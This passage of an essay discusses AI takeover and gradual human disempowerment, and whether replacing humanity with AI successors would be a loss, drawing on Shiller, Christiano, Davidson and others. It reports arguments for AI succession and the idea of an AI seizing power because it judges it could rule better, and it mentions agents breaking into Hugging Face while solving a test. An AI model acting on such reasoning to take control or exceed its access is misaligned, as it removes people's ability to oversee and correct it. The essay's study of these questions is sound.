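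4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. New laws make it easier for AI systems to own property and run firms without human directors.
5. People can still vote, but AI systems advise the parties, write the news and manage the food supply. Any government that tried to remove them would risk a shortage, and a country that gave them up alone would fall behind its rivals.

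The loss in this example comes from the way choices combine, as in Assadi's account of competition, and changes in one institution make it harder to protect the others. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover or disobeying an instruction, and each firm may get exactly the service it paid for. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they can often tax their citizens lightly and give less weight to what those citizens want.

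This case is not a very good fit for the picture of a second species taking over. It may involve many systems that people own and use, rather than a single successor with its own goals. Much the same result could even benefit a few people, who would keep their power while everyone else lost theirs. Whether to call that human disempowerment depends on whose influence counts, a question that Sienicki and Sienicki say any measure of human agency has to answer.

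Besides extinction, they define two other permanent endpoints. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilised future, which need not resemble present society. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it, even if they stay healthy and rich. The three endpoints can overlap, and none has to come before another.

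Because disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, the formula for catastrophes leaves part of the risk out. The full probability of a permanent loss is:

p × (1 − Q) + probability of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide catastrophe involving AI, and one in ten such catastrophes would lead to permanent loss. Catastrophes then contribute 1 per cent to the total risk of permanent loss. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 4 per cent, and someone who studied only disasters would miss three-quarters of it. These numbers are again only illustrative. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, and there is much less evidence about gradual disempowerment than about how to count a disaster's victims.

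### Whether people could reverse a gradual loss

People often delegate decisions without permanently losing control. Shareholders appoint managers and voters elect governments, and both can change their minds. A slow process also gives people years to notice that something is wrong, pass laws and try different arrangements. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the rules.

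They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to recover it. A country whose citizens have very little influence today may have excellent prospects of reform. Even a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain what would stop people from reversing it.

One explanation, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that people may lose the means of reversing the process as they lose influence. If the chance of reversal is 20 per cent in every decade, the probability that people have not regained control after 200 years is about 1 per cent. But if the chance starts at 20 per cent and halves each decade, because people become more dependent on AI and have less to bargain with, the probability that they never regain control is about 65 per cent. In that case, most of their chance of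 regaining it comes in the first few decades.

We don't yet have strong evidence about which of these patterns is more realistic. Dependence on electricity has grown for more than a century, and nobody can easily give it up, but people can still change who runs the power stations and under what laws. AI would be different if it also made those decisions, wrote the laws and controlled the forces that might otherwise make it obey. Until then, the objection that people could reverse the process seems sound, particularly for countries that keep working alternatives and test whether they can use them.

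## Whether being replaced would be a loss

Some writers think a future belonging to machines could be as good as a human one, or better, and a few think people should plan to make way for it. Others think no successor could make up for the loss of humanity.

### Machines as children

The best-known image of the hopeful view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent machines as humanity's children. Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and Moravec expected the machines to inherit that culture and develop it much faster than biology allows. He thought people could be proud of these descendants. He also expected humans to eventually fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left to seek their own fortunes.

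Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks a succession of this kind is inevitable. He argues that no authority speaks for all of humanity and could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as a horror.

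Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, that doesn't make it good. The comparison with children also assumes that our successors would have feelings and roughly human wants. Parents know that a baby can feel, and they expect it to grow up wanting much of what other people want. One family's children also don't normally end every other family's line.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives an argument that does not depend on inevitability. It runs roughly as follows:

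1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness and love.
2. They will be able to leave out many human flaws, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans, and might need fewer resources to live them.
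4. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever supports humans is not available to support artificial beings.
5. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out at a low cost to people already alive, by having fewer children in each generation.
7. So once such beings are possible, people should bring about human extinction and devote the resources to them.

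Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company. He also does not call replacement an obligation. He accepts that people may have a right to choose human children, but he thinks replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

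The fifth premise, which Shiller calls the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is the argument's main moral claim. He defends it by starting from the widely held view that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves if future generations will suffer greatly as a result. This seems wrong even if those people would never have been born had we chosen differently. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we have a reason to benefit future generations.

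A choice that determines who will exist brings about one group of people or another, without raising or lowering the well-being of any particular future person. If one group would have lives worth 60 and the other lives worth 80, choosing the first group means choosing the lower level of well-being. That is true whether we call the choice harming or failing to help, even if harming people is usually worse. Shiller adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so a rule that counted only the bad effects would forbid nearly all such policies.

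Shiller considers three objections. One is that struggle and failure give human life its depth. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. Designers could give artificial beings whatever limitations would make their lives better.

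Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. He replies that starting again would probably be easier than repairing a body that was never designed for repair, and that improved humans would still need food and a lot of space.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial beings could be far more varied, and suggests keeping small communities of humans if the species is worth preserving for its own sake.

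But if a few humans can stay, it is not obvious why the others must go. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the energy the Sun gives off. Machines that didn't need air or farmland could live elsewhere and use some of the energy that misses the Earth, so they might lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to humans. The fourth premise is plausible only while humans and machines have to share the Earth. Without that premise, Shiller's principle may still favour creating happy machines, but it no longer favours human extinction.

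Living side by side could still cause conflict. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers digital minds that benefit more than humans from the same resources. Such minds might have stronger moral claims to public aid and natural resources, leaving less for people. The world could then become better, judged impartially, while humans became worse off, even if nobody violated their rights.

### Which machines would be good successors

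Shiller assumes that people could choose their successors' characters. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers *unaligned* AI, which people have failed to align with what they want. In a 2018 post that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* discusses, he describes a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks this intuition comes from comparing AI to children, though comparing it to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe in pursuit of profit, or of some goal once connected with profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value.

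Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

A good successor's future must therefore be worth more than 90. His rough guess was that letting most unaligned AIs flourish would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, which would put their futures well below 90. He added that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

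He also warns against confusing whether an AI deserves our concern with whether it would do anything good with the universe. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares this with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer. We can believe that about chimpanzees without wanting them to run the world. People who sympathise with AI might confuse the two questions more easily, since companies can design AI systems to seem sympathetic.

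Christiano argues that some unaligned minds could be good successors. He imagines developers simulating the Earth until an intelligent species evolves there. Shortly before the species reaches our level of technology, the developers show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and might receive another from its simulators, and all would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. Less generous civilisations could accept a world without giving one up, so the developers would first test whether the simulated species would make the same offer.

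Christiano calls the plan implausible and even insane, but the moral argument behind it is serious. If we would want powerful aliens to give us a chance, we may have some reason to do the same for minds unlike ours. A reader objected that a species chosen for its kindness already shares the values that matter most, so it is not really unaligned. The objection is reasonable, and it makes the thought experiment much less reassuring about an AI that nobody selected for kindness.

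### Whether the successors would feel anything

Greaves thinks replacement need not be a catastrophe if the successors are sentient as well as intelligent. People disagree about whether machines could be sentient.

Shiller argues briefly that machines could have experiences. Engineers are getting better at making artificial parts that do what neurons do. If neurons produce all human behaviour, enough of these parts, connected in the right way, would behave as a person does. He says it is debatable whether they would also feel as a person does. But we already infer from animals' behaviour, and from the similarity between the processes that cause it and our own, that animals have experiences, and we could reason about such machines in the same way.

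Theories of consciousness differ on whether this inference holds. In many of them, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain running on a computer would be conscious. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on physical structure, so the same copy on an ordinary computer would have almost no experience, even if it behaved exactly like the original. No test of behaviour could settle which theory is right. Language models raise a further problem, because they have learned from many human descriptions of feelings and could produce similar descriptions without having any feelings.

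Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to think we may never know whether machines are conscious. But he points out that someone who rejects replacement only for this reason has not said whether it would be acceptable if the machines were conscious. They might have to answer that question if we had a better theory of mind.

Even an unfeeling AI might create other beings with good lives, as Greaves points out, but it would need a reason to do so. If it created conscious beings only as workers, and pain turned out to be a useful way to direct them, it might fill the universe with suffering.

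Successors could also be conscious and happy but have goals of little worth. For example, trillions of minds might spend a billion years doing nothing but tightening bolts, feeling intense pleasure each time. This is a wonderful future if only the total amount of pleasure matters, but a very poor one for someone who also values friendship, knowledge or art.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

People may prefer humans simply because they are human. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this preference in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death in 2003. Critics consider the preference a prejudice like racism or sexism. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes Williams as saying that this criticism involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

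Williams thought the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter more than other creatures. In his view, people value things from their own perspective, and being human is part of that perspective. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude, after careful study, that things will never go well in our part of the universe until they remove us. If some humans agreed to help them, Williams thought it would make sense to ask which side those humans were on.

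The philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known critic of this view. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that he popularised the word *speciesism* for a bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of others. Singer replied to Williams that people have often asked "which side are you on?", for example in wars and ethnic conflicts, to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. The philosopher Julian Savulescu also objects that species membership is morally arbitrary. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against both critics.

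The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* argue that humans who side with other creatures are also judging from a human point of view. So giving up the universe's point of view doesn't show that we should be loyal to our own species. We still have to decide which loyalties are acceptable.

Loyalty to family suggests a partial answer. Most people think parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child to give theirs a new heart. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to step aside for happier beings without justifying cruelty to them. Williams's argument is therefore strongest as a defence of people who reject Shiller's proposal, and it doesn't show that the world would contain less of value if they accepted it.

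For someone who cares about Adams's human project, the loss would depend on how much of that project the successors carried on. Moravec's machines might continue mathematics or astronomy and keep human music and stories alive, but they could not continue anyone's family in the ordinary sense.

### Death by superintelligence

In a 2025 paper, Torres asks why it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. In the main example, the machine invents physics that no human can understand and everybody dies within a week. Torres doubts that anything like this will happen and considers only machines that would not be worthy successors.

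Apart from a few fringe groups that want everyone killed, people who hold any of the three positions on extinction would condemn these deaths. The positions differ on how to value the absence of people afterward. On equivalence views it adds nothing to the harm, on further-loss views it makes the harm much greater, and pro-extinctionists consider it an improvement.

Torres clarifies the disagreement by varying how people die out. In one version, the superintelligence uses good arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity disappears peacefully over 120 years. Only people with further-loss views would object to this.

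People with equivalence views may disagree about another version, in which everyone dies instantly, without pain or warning. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. Someone with an equivalence view who agreed with him might find nothing bad in such an extinction, but most philosophers think that losing the rest of one's life is a harm.

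Torres also lists losses unrelated to future happiness. One is that the universe might lose the only beings able to act for moral reasons. Another comes from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who thought that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them. A successor that could make moral choices and cared about human history might prevent both losses, so they are stronger objections to an empty world than to replacement by such a successor.

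### The same successors by agreement or by force

We can compare two cases to separate the value of the successors from any wrong done in replacing us. In an agreed succession, people freely choose to have no more children and leave the world to conscious, happy machines. In a violent succession, the same machines kill everyone and then live the same lives as in the first case. The table applies the main positions to both cases.

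| Position | Agreed succession | Violent succession |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Nothing bad | Terrible, because of the killing |
| Total welfare | A gain if the machines are better off than humans would have been | Almost the same gain |
| Pro-extinctionism | Good for ending human suffering, if the machines do not suffer in our place | The killing is terrible, but what follows may be better |
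| Adams's project | A loss, unless the machines carry the project on | The same loss, and a betrayal of people still taking part in it |
| Loyalty to humanity | A loss that people may be free to accept | A loss, and an attack they should resist |

The row for total welfare is the most troubling. If the eight billion people alive would each have lived another 40 years, the killing costs:

8 × 10^9 × 40 = 3.2 × 10^11 years of life

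With Bostrom's figure of 10^18 years of life still to come on Earth, this is about one part in three million. Someone who cared only about the total would prefer the violent succession if it made the machines' future even a millionth better. Few people would accept that, which suggests that people have rights a better future cannot outweigh, or at least not so easily. Anyone who believes in such rights can welcome happy machines and still regard a violent takeover as one of the worst possible crimes. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe, then needs a separate argument about how good the machines' future would be.

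In real life, violence would also be evidence of what the successors are like. Minds willing to kill eight billion people for a planet are less likely to treat one another well, so we should expect a worse future from them. The comparison removes this evidence by assuming that the machines are the same in both cases.

Shiller's proposal also assumes that everybody agrees, which is very unlikely. If nine people in ten decided to have no children, the remaining 800 million could carry on, about as many people as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. Humanity would end by consent only if nearly everyone agreed, in every generation until the last. Because the proposal excludes force, it would probably produce a smaller human population living alongside the machines.

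### Values that came about by accident

Developers might also create worthwhile successors by accident. If the machines turned out to be kind, curious and happy, their lives would not seem to be worth less just because nobody had planned those traits. Human goodness was not planned either, since it arose through natural selection. Shiller thinks it is irrelevant that artificial beings would be made of silicon, and whether anyone planned their character seems equally irrelevant.

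But an accidental origin matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to hand over control. Developers who have chosen an AI's values and can check that it has them have a reason to expect a good future, but they need a different reason if its values are a by-product of training for something else.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people are too pessimistic about such AIs. Many picture an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, and assume its preferences will be alien or random unless developers make extraordinary efforts to shape them. AI systems learn from human writing, so their values may well be less random than many assume. But values only slightly different from ours could lead to a very different world if a powerful AI pursued them to extremes. Even if the outcome were good, the developers would have risked everyone's future.

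### A human dictator or an AI takeover

Preventing an AI takeover would not guarantee a good future, because someone might use obedient AI to seize the world. Davidson (2025) compares the two outcomes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would do less harm.

He starts from the premise that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He considers current models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. But we have to compare the kinds of AI systems and people that would seize power, because those are not the average ones.

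An example shows why this could reverse the result. We can score people and AI systems by how well they would use control of the world, and assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 50, and about two-thirds of them are within 10 points of that. AI systems average 60, but they are less predictable, and two-thirds are within 30 points. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, their average scores are:

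Humans who would seize power: about 26
AI systems that would seize power: about 14

The average AI system is better than the average human here, but the average AI usurper is worse than the average human one.

Davidson then questions the idea of a single cut-off. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mainly on how far it accepts human control and respects other people's rights, and less on what kind of future it wants. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values. An AI might take over because it cared about human welfare and thought it could do a better job than humans.

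A human who took over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have those traits. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a dictator who listened to AI advisers could avoid them too. On the other hand, some rulers do terrible things mainly to gain or keep power. A dictator with absolute security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone.

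Part of Davidson's case depends on AI systems continuing to behave well, and he gives a reason to doubt that they will. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward it for finishing the job. It could then acquire drives, such as using resources efficiently, that would be worth little as the aims of a civilisation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to solve a test are closer to this than to the kind assistants he had in mind.

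Not everyone agrees with him. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better on average.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a loss. A dictator who kept people alive might leave Adams's project damaged but still human, and most people loyal to their species would presumably prefer that to extinction. Judged by total welfare, a cruel dictatorship lasting a billion years could be far worse than a civilisation of contented machines. Davidson's comparison is mainly about how well each ruler would use the future, so someone who also values human survival has an extra reason to fear an AI that would kill us.

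### Choosing before the answers are known

People may have to decide about successors before they know whether machines can feel or which moral view is right. Since extinction is irreversible, there is a strong case for waiting.

For instance, a human future might be worth 100 and a future of happy machines 150, while unfeeling machines would be worth nothing. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the machines are conscious, the choices are worth:

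Replace humanity now: 0.7 × 150 = 105
Never replace it: 100
Find out first, then choose: 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 100 = 135

Replacement looks slightly better than refusing for ever, but waiting is much better than either. Waiting remains better than immediate replacement unless the chance of losing everything in the meantime exceeds about 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that people will eventually learn whether replacement would be a loss and act on it, since waiting would gain nothing if they never could.

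Christiano gives the same reason for preferring aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor. With aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what they want and still hand over the universe later, but they could not take it back from a successor that refused to return it.

Delay would also be a loss if happy machines would add value every year. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered a related loss, the enormous number of lives that will never exist if people settle space later than they could. He nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1 per cent of it, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth waiting that long.

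People alive today have less time to wait for advanced AI. About 60 million die each year, and it might save many of them by curing diseases or slowing ageing. If it could prevent half of all deaths, 300 million more people would die during a ten-year delay. That is nearly 4 per cent of the world's population, so on a simple count of people alive today, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by about four percentage points or more. A person with a fatal illness might understandably want to move faster. But this is a drawback of delaying useful AI, and people could use AI in medicine without letting it replace them.

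The value of waiting also depends on the thinking people do in the meantime. An essay from Forethought warns that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of people in this century, some of which may be seriously wrong. It argues that if people hand over power, they should hand it to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and can change their minds. This would reduce the danger of preserving our mistakes, but people would have to judge which systems reason well about ethics before they had settled the ethical questions themselves.

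If people keep control while they decide, they could also wrong the machines. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. Confining an AI, rewriting its goals or switching it off may be sensible if it is a tool, but could seriously wrong it if it is a person. People could avoid this conflict by not creating systems that might be conscious until they know more, and they could still choose to create them later.
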